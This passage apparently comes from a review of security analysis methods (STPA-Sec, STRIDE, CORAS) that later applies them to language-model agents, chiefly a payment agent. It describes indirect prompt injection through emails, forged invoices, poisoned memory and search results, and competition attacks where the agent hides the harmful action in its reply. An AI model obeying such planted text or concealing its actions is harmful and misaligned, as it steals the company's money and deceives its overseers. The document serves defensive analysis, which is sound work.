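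Sahay and colleagues studied a ship's ballast system, which pumps water into and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced. A controller on the bridge instructs an engine controller, which commands the pump. They listed 17 unsafe control actions for the command "start pump". They then applied STRIDE to the two controllers and the ballast tank, which produced 18 risk ratings. None of the seven high ratings was for the tank, because an attacker would first have to get through the systems above it.

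Their third method, CORAS, has experts draw diagrams that lead from a threat through a vulnerability to an unwanted incident. The researchers considered a collision or a change of route unlikely because the crew would notice by looking out of the window, while a wrong water level might go unnoticed for some time. CORAS handles accidental causes as well as attacks, but it depends on the experts to think of them. Sahay and colleagues concluded that STPA-Sec was good at finding hazards that arise between working components, and STRIDE at listing the threats to each component.

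The researchers' list of 17 entries is weaker than it looks. In three entries under "given" and three under "not given", a person, a component failure or a hacker compromises the engine controller. These are causes, which belong in the last step of the analysis. The researchers explain that the right amount of ballast depends on whether the ship is in shallow or deep water, but none of the entries mentions depth. A better list would probably have been quite different, so the study does not show how well STPA-Sec can perform.

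Such problems also occur outside research. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a project with poor initial results. The team had used the terms of STPA but skipped most of the activities that J3307, the standard for the method, requires. They had no formal training and no experienced person to guide them. When analysts are new to one of the methods being compared, the results therefore partly reflect their training.

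In *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) examined the system through which a car receives diagnostic requests and software updates. They adapted STPA to follow the data instead of the commands, and found 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios. They compared the scenarios with an attack tree from EVITA, a vehicle security research project. The tree covered the installation of software through the diagnostic socket and contained five objects of attack and ten methods. Every method matched at least one scenario, but some scenarios had no counterpart in the tree, such as one where somebody bypasses a check and it still reports success.

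This comparison favours the adapted method less than it seems to. One scenario is essentially that someone modifies the algorithm for malicious purposes, which is broad enough to match many specific attacks. An adversary who uses up computing resources appears once for each of three functions. The scenarios also cover a whole class of systems, while the tree covers only one use of them. The researchers who designed the new method also did the matching.

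*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) summarises another comparison, by Wei and Madnick, on remote software updates. STPA-Sec identified more hazards than CHASSIS, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. This agrees with the results from the boat and the ship, where analysts found out more about the system's behaviour by examining commands and more about the data by examining data. The agreement is plausible, but it comes from single cases in which the analysts usually judged their own work.

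### What a fair test would require

A stronger study would give the same system to several teams, train each team in one method, allow them equal time, and have outsiders rate the severity of the findings without knowing which method produced them. Tuma et al. came closer to this when they compared two threat modelling techniques. They observed teams using the techniques and recorded how the teams spent their time, what they found and how much their security expertise mattered. They found no difference between the techniques in productivity or in how early the teams discovered high-priority threats.

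According to Jawad and colleagues, this work compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that concentrates on the critical parts of a design. Teams found the same number of threats in a given time with either technique, but about twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE. The boat study counted threats without rating them, so it would have missed such a difference.

In 2014, Young and Leveson announced a formal comparison of STPA-Sec with real red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. The red teams would use traditional techniques such as attack trees. Young and Leveson expected to finish the comparison that spring, but no result appears to have been published, and none of the later comparisons cites one.

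The closest substitute for a direct comparison is the drone-swarm exercise, in which the attackers anticipated attacks that the defenders had missed. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-Sec* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026), the slide deck on the exercise, contrasts a traditional red team, which looks for ways round the security controls, with one that designs attacks to cause the most harmful behaviour. But both sides used a form of STPA-Sec, so the results don't establish whether a traditional team would have found more or fewer attacks.

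Sustainability Leaders Network's short biography, *William Young*, states that the US Air Force made a modified version of STPA-Sec the baseline for mission analysis in its new Mission Defense Teams. This suggests that a large organisation considers the method usable, but not that it finds more attacks than STRIDE. Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended or automated threat modelling, and there seems to be no direct comparison with STPA-Sec from those years.

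### Secrets and programming errors

The main objection to control-structure analysis is that it neglects confidentiality. Yu and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that a control structure represents requests and responses between a workshop computer and a car, but not the possibility of eavesdropping. Sahay and colleagues likewise find that the causes considered in STPA-Sec concern integrity and availability. An eavesdropper changes no commands or feedback, so the car still behaves as it should.

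One reply is that the analyst can list information disclosure as a loss. This worked in Yu and colleagues' own example, a smartphone that unlocks a car over Bluetooth. They listed leaked information among the system's vulnerabilities and then analysed the phone's registration with a server. Even with ordinary STPA-Sec, they found that registration could succeed but reveal the password, and they identified an eavesdropper on the connection as one possible cause. The method can therefore find leaks if the analyst considers them for each command.

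However, listing the loss is not enough. Torkildson and colleagues had "loss of information" on their list from the beginning and still overlooked the missing encryption. They explain that, to an analyst looking at control loops, encryption seems relevant only to logging. The analyst has to link each loss to a hazard and test every command against that hazard, including commands that do what they should.

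Eavesdropping can also help an attacker prepare an attack on control, as in the lane-keeping attack built from recordings. An analyst who dismissed unencrypted readings because they reveal nothing valuable would have missed the weakness that made that attack possible.

Yu and colleagues' data-flow variant, STPA-DFSec, addresses the objection more thoroughly. It keeps the four steps of STPA but replaces commands with functions that process data, such as encrypting, sending or checking a message. The analyst asks what happens if a function doesn't run, runs in a harmful way or takes too long. For example, when the phone should encrypt data for the server, it might skip the encryption and report success, use a forged key or a malicious algorithm, or take so long that the connection fails. The analyst then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, its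 computing resources and its links.

For the car key, the researchers found that one STPA-Sec scenario, maliciously modified phone software, corresponded to three more specific scenarios in the variant. Conversely, a single fault in the encryption affected several commands, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same function. The variant therefore locates a weakness more precisely but describes its consequences less well. For the emergency brake, sending "34 m" from the radar to the brake computer is the same function whether or not another car is close behind, so the variant's analysis omits the context that makes braking dangerous.

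An error in the modem's software may let an intruder in, but neither a control structure nor a data-flow diagram would show it, because neither contains the program's code. STRIDE helps only by directing attention to the modem. Marques and colleagues note that STRIDE does not describe specific methods of attack, so they add the CAPEC catalogue and plan to add databases of software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities. Finding an unreported error still requires reviewing the code or testing the device.

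### Combining the methods

Most researchers who have compared the methods recommend using them together. Sahay and colleagues suggest feeding the threats found with STRIDE into STPA-Sec and CORAS. *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions that Liu and colleagues added STRIDE to STPA-SafeSec, the variant that maps functions onto components. They also used a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, to estimate the risks for connected vehicles.

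Torkildson and colleagues would begin with threat modelling on a data-flow diagram, continue with STPA, and return to the data-flow diagram when looking for the causes of unsafe commands. The best argument for this order is the 4G connection on the Revolt, which appeared only when they thought about data before commands. But the improvement probably came from drawing the connection, not from analysing its threats first. An analyst who starts with STRIDE also has to judge dozens of threats without knowing which losses they could cause. It therefore seems better to draw both diagrams early but to let the losses guide the work:

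1. Agree on the losses, including the disclosure of information.
2. Draw the control structure and convert it into a data-flow diagram. Add the flows that play no part in control, such as the upload of the brake's log. If one of them gives somebody a way to reach a controller, add that party to the control structure too.
3. Find the unsafe control actions and work out how much interference causes each one.
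4. Apply STRIDE to the components and flows, and link each threat to the attack scenarios it could start or to a loss of information.
5. Build attack trees for the worst scenarios, rate their feasibility, and review and test the components on the cheapest routes.

The log upload shows what combining the two methods adds. It plays no part in braking, so an analyst with only the control structure would probably leave it out. Using STRIDE, the analyst would also examine the gateway the upload passes through, where a flaw could let an outsider onto the vehicle network. The control structure then shows that the outsider could delay the brake command by more than 0.25 s while the car approaches an obstacle. This gives the engineers a route from the internet to a collision and a time limit to test the defence against. If the flaw gave access only to the log, it would still be listed as a threat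 to the owner's privacy.

Rating feasibility in the last step fills a gap that Sahay and colleagues found in all three of their methods, none of which considers how easy a component is to attack or how skilled the attacker is. Software may soon do much of this step. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* presents DefenseWeaver, a tool that generates and assesses attack paths for vehicles. In the paper's 2025 comparison, the tool took an average of 0.43 minutes, while human experts took 36. Its paths scored higher than theirs for logic (3.62 against 3.43) and much higher for detail (3.88 against 2.74). Users must still supply the threat scenarios, and an analyst who has worked through the control structure can provide these, including their context and time limits.

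## Analysing software agents built on language models

A language model can also be the controller in a control loop. Software agents built on such models read documents, write programs and send payments, and analysts can examine them in much the same way as the emergency brake. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox and bank account so that the agent can pay suppliers' invoices.

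### The loop of a payment agent

The model acts through tool calls. A tool call names a function, such as "send payment", and supplies its inputs, such as an account number and an amount. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent runs. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request enter the context, which is the text the model uses to compute its next output. The model generates a tool call, ordinary software executes it, and the result joins the context before the next cycle.

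| Part of the loop | Emergency brake | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Brake computer | Language model |
| Control algorithm | Braking rule | What the model learned in training, plus the developer's instructions |
| Process model | Stored gap and speeds | Text in the context |
| Command | "Brake" | Tool call, such as "send payment" |
| Actuator | Hydraulic unit | Payment software and the bank's interface |
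| Controlled process | Moving car | The company's money and debts |
| Feedback | Radar, camera and wheel-speed readings | Emails, invoices and the bank's confirmations |

An employee gives the agent its tasks, and a manager sets spending limits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems partly by how rarely people check them compared with how often they act. The employee may therefore learn of a payment only after the agent has made several more. Analysts can overlook the companies that supply the model and the tools. The model's supplier may replace it with a new version. The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that a malicious description can bias this choice before any tool has run.

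### Unsafe payments

The losses are stolen money, suppliers who stop delivering, and leaked business secrets. Two hazards matter for the command "send payment". The first is an undue payment, where money goes to someone the company does not owe, or is sent before the company owes it. The second is an overdue debt, which the company has not paid by the due date.

| Type | Unsafe control action by the agent | Hazard |
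|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not send payment when an approved invoice falls due | Overdue debt |
| Given | Sends payment for goods that the company did not order | Undue payment |
| Given, wrong value | Pays a genuine invoice into an account that the supplier does not own | Both |
| Given again | Sends payment for an invoice that the company has already paid | Undue payment |
| Too early | Sends payment before the goods have arrived, when the contract requires delivery first | Undue payment |
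| Too late | First sends payment after the due date | Overdue debt |
| Stopped too soon | Cancels instalments while part of the debt remains | Overdue debt |
| Applied too long | Keeps a standing payment running after the contract has ended | Undue payment |

The last two rows apply only to standing payments and instalments. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine-learning components, checks for wrong order separately from wrong timing. This suits agents because they choose the order of their steps.

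Some of these entries need no attack on the model. If an attacker delays the bank's confirmation, the invoice still looks unpaid in the agent's context, and the agent may pay it again. The engineers can prevent this by having the payment software accept each invoice number only once.

### Feedback that can give orders

A radar can send the brake computer a false distance, but its signal cannot carry an instruction to ignore pedestrians, because the computer treats every radar reading as a distance. A language model, however, receives its instructions and feedback as text in the same context. Wang and colleagues explain that separators mark the different parts, but the model processes them as one sequence, with no separation of privileges. A sentence in an email can therefore have the same effect as a request from the employee. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. It is indirect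 if the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as an email or a web page.

In the control structure, an arrow that should carry only feedback can also carry commands. Anyone who can email the company can therefore reach the agent without going through the employee. To impersonate a component on a car's network, an attacker first has to get access to that network, whereas here they may need only an email address. Checking the sender doesn't solve the problem, because a genuine supplier may forward a document that somebody else wrote.

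*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) treats injection as a failure to maintain a stable hierarchy of authority among the sources an agent reads. It recommends that the model only propose actions and that separate software decide which to allow.

### Changing the tool or changing the value

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, and one message contains a hidden instruction to pay €4,800 to the attacker. The mail software returns the message, its text enters the model's context, and the model generates a "send payment" call. The bank makes the payment because the request comes from the company's authorised software. The engineers can block this attack by disabling the payment tool while the agent summarises mail.

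Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €4,800, and an attacker has sent a copy with a different account number. The attacker's message contains no instructions for the agent. The agent finds the invoice, checks the amount and the date, and pays the attacker, a mistake a human clerk could also make. The task requires all of these tool calls, so disabling tools would stop genuine payments too. The engineers have to protect the account number itself, for instance by having the payment software accept only numbers from a supplier register that the agent cannot change.

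*AttriGuard* (2026) calls the order to pay a control-flow attack and the false account number a data-flow attack. It considers data-flow attacks harder to defend against, for the reason just given.

Text that contains no explicit instruction can still change which action an agent takes, not just the values it uses. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a malicious online guide that gives the agent no explicit instruction but still leads it to run a harmful script. Control-flow attacks can also be hard to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a poisoned search result describes a false company procedure, and the agent sends its material to an outside address instead of processing it locally. The paper argues that software that tracks copied data will miss this change of tool. The example isn't purely a control-flow attack,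 because the outside address comes from the poisoned text. A message that persuades the agent to call "send payment" instead of "hold payment" might leave no copied data to track.

An attacker can delay either attack if the agent has a memory. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent for an invoice on Monday and has it store the details, then asks it to pay on Tuesday. A false account number stored on Monday does no harm until the agent pays. The emergency brake replaces its stored distance many times a second, but an agent's memory may keep a false entry until somebody deletes it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) found that planted memories could change which tools an agent chose and the order in which it used them. In its tests, harmless memories never caused the changes the attacks were meant to cause.

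### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Just over 3% of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, with success rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Such an attack also falsifies the feedback to the human controller, as Stuxnet did with the operators' screens.

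The participants knew the preceding conversation and the exact action they had to cause, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not as real-world frequencies. Still, successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests that the participants weren't running out of ideas. Even a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

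Newer models resist the older attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with fixed wording stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks reused from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against some recent models. However, in the paper's own test, a stronger automated attacker still succeeded, even against models that had seemed robust, and every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable.

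The injected instructions in the test were for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the researchers switched off the protections outside the Gemini models. The results therefore show whether a model obeys text in its feedback, not how often an attacker would succeed in stealing money. A good score may not last as attackers improve, so it seems prudent to assume that injection can cause any tool call available to the agent, and to put the constraints outside the model.

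### Deriving rules for a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to work out what those constraints should be. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and every tool has worked as intended.

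The researchers derive the losses from what the people involved value. The user could lose privacy through a leak, and other attendees could get important news too late. Next, they ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change. The published example includes neither a control structure nor the four types of unsafe control action, so it omits entries such as moving a meeting that has already begun.

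A model might interpret "essential details" differently each time, so the researchers turn the requirements into rules that software can check. All details of an event are private to anyone who isn't attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each person attending. Software outside the agent would check each tool call and apply one of four kinds of rule. The payment examples here are illustrative:

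| Rule | Calendar agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details must not enter an email | An account number from an email must not reach the payment tool |
| Require | An email to each person must follow a change | A record in the accounts must follow a payment |
| Allow without asking | The first notice after a change | A payment under €500 to a registered supplier |
| Ask the user | Whether to include private information | Whether to pay a newly registered supplier |

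Asking about everything would be easier to design, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention when an agent asks too often.

The software needs information about which data is private or untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, to require every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far its output can be trusted. These labels are also attack points, because a malicious tool could mark a false account number as trusted. They suggest limiting companies' agents to tools from trusted suppliers or having the labels certified.

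They tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent with the requirements in the modelled system, provided the labels are correct. The test did not use a working agent, and the software to enforce the rules had not yet been built.

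The rules can also conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent may have to list them to find the clash, and it could then never send the notices that another rule requires. Privacy labels, if applied strictly, would also make the meeting's new time private, because the agent chose it based on the medical appointment. Somebody therefore has to decide that the agent may release the new time.

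### Planning before reading the mail

Girrens and Wang built and tested SPA, a system that enforces such labels. One model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using only the user's request, a list of tools and short descriptions of stored results. This model never receives the tools' outputs, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a payment to the plan. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text, and ordinary software carries out the plan exactly.

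This stops many control-flow attacks, but the plan could still pass a false account number to the payment tool. Each value therefore has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I, which records how trustworthy it is. Data may flow from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(source) ≥ I(destination)

A value that depends on several sources gets the highest of their confidentiality levels and the lowest of their integrity levels. Suppose untrusted data has integrity 0 and the payment tool requires 1. An account number from an email has integrity 0, so if a plan passes that number to the payment tool, the software rejects the whole plan before running any of it. A summary of that email also has integrity 0, and so does any step that runs only because of what the email contained.

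Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and on their own version that splits each task into several requests. With the planner reading the tools' ordinary descriptions, the results were:

| Test | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Plan first | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | Plan first, with labels | 29.0% | 0.0% |
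| Several requests | Plan first | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | Plan first, with labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The labels reduced successful attacks in the one-request test from four out of 949 to zero, but they also cut completed tasks by nearly half. About 53% of runs ended because the software rejected the plan. At least two of the attacks counted as successful in the last row came from runs with rejected plans, so that row's success rate probably overstates the danger.

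This trade-off looks poor, perhaps because the benchmark hardly tests what the labels are for. Its attacks mostly plant instructions, which planning first already blocks, and Girrens and Wang say it only weakly tests delayed attacks through memory. A benchmark with many false account numbers might show a much larger benefit from the labels. Girrens and Wang also used a single small model and no ordinary agent for comparison, so the figures don't show how many task failures planning first causes by itself.

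Setting separate requirements for each value in a tool call could recover some of the lost tasks, and Girrens and Wang suggest this as future work. SPA checks all the values together, so it would reject a payment whose account number comes from a trusted register if the amount comes from an emailed invoice. An analyst who has listed the unsafe payments knows that the account number needs the strictest protection, while a limit may be enough for the amount.

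Planning first also weakens the control loop. The plan can contain conditions, such as paying only if the invoice is due, but the model cannot change the plan in response to what it finds. This works for routine invoices but not for negotiating a new meeting time by email. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested eight defences on tasks that depend on information the agent finds along the way. Many defences had done well in earlier tests by suppressing such information, and none combined strong protection, useful work and speed.

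### Testing the system around the model

Walsh and colleagues designed their drone-swarm exercise partly in response to a criticism of how companies test generative AI. They cite earlier research at the Software Engineering Institute, which found that red teams focus on attacking the model instead of the system and don't connect their findings to real-world harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also argues that security work has to cover the model's behaviour within the larger loop.

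The injection tests partly support this. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next step after it read the planted text, and they deliberately chose harmless target actions. The competition specified harmful actions, but not the other controls a company might have. Neither result shows whether a bank would have refused the payment.

In the drone swarm, the human supervisor states a goal to an agent, which sends mission commands through a tool server to the drones' flight controls. The attacking team did not know this design, but reasoned that any such system must plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone on its route, and recognise what to report. The defenders' system did have all five responsibilities, and the attackers looked for ways to disturb them. An outsider could reason the same way about the payment agent, which must identify the supplier,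 the amount and the approval.

The slides name 20 of the attacks, and only two of these target the language model. One is a prompt injection placed in the physical surroundings, and the other uses false alarms to corrupt the model's memory. The other 18 include attacks that drain a drone's battery or overwhelm the supervisor with alerts from several drones. The list is consistent with Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that STPA-Sec gives a red team a broader view of the system.

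### Where the analogy strains

The emergency brake has so few commands that an analyst can test them all, but some agents have no such short list. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents that read screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. An analyst can still draw "send payment" as one arrow, just as "climb" stands for many movements of a pilot's controls. But software that checks the agent's commands may receive only a click at a position on the screen, which could approve a payment or close a window. A later component then has to enforce the constraint. For example, the bank could refuse transfers to unregistered accounts. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task because they find it hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones.

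The process model is also harder to inspect. An analyst can compare the brake's stored distance with the real one, but an agent's context may contain thousands of words and two different account numbers for the same supplier. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* points out that program code determines how data flows through ordinary software, while the flow through a language model is ambiguous. The analyst therefore can't tell from the context alone which number the model will use. Keeping the account number, the most important value, in a supplier register outside the language model makes that part of the process model explicit again.

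Finally, the same input can lead to different tool calls, because the software that runs a model usually chooses each word partly at random. An agent that passes a test once may therefore fail it the next time. If an agent made an unsafe payment in 1% of runs, a series of 300 tests would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failure. Attackers also search for inputs that cause failures, so tests with ordinary emails are weak evidence of how an agent will behave under attack. The results may also no longer apply if the supplier replaces the model after the tests.

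The table of unsafe payments is still valid, since paying the wrong account is dangerous however rarely it happens. The search for causes is affected more, because "the model follows text in an email" could explain nearly every entry, and engineers learn very little from seeing it repeated beside each one. They learn more by asking who can write to each feedback path and which software outside the model would stop the resulting payment.
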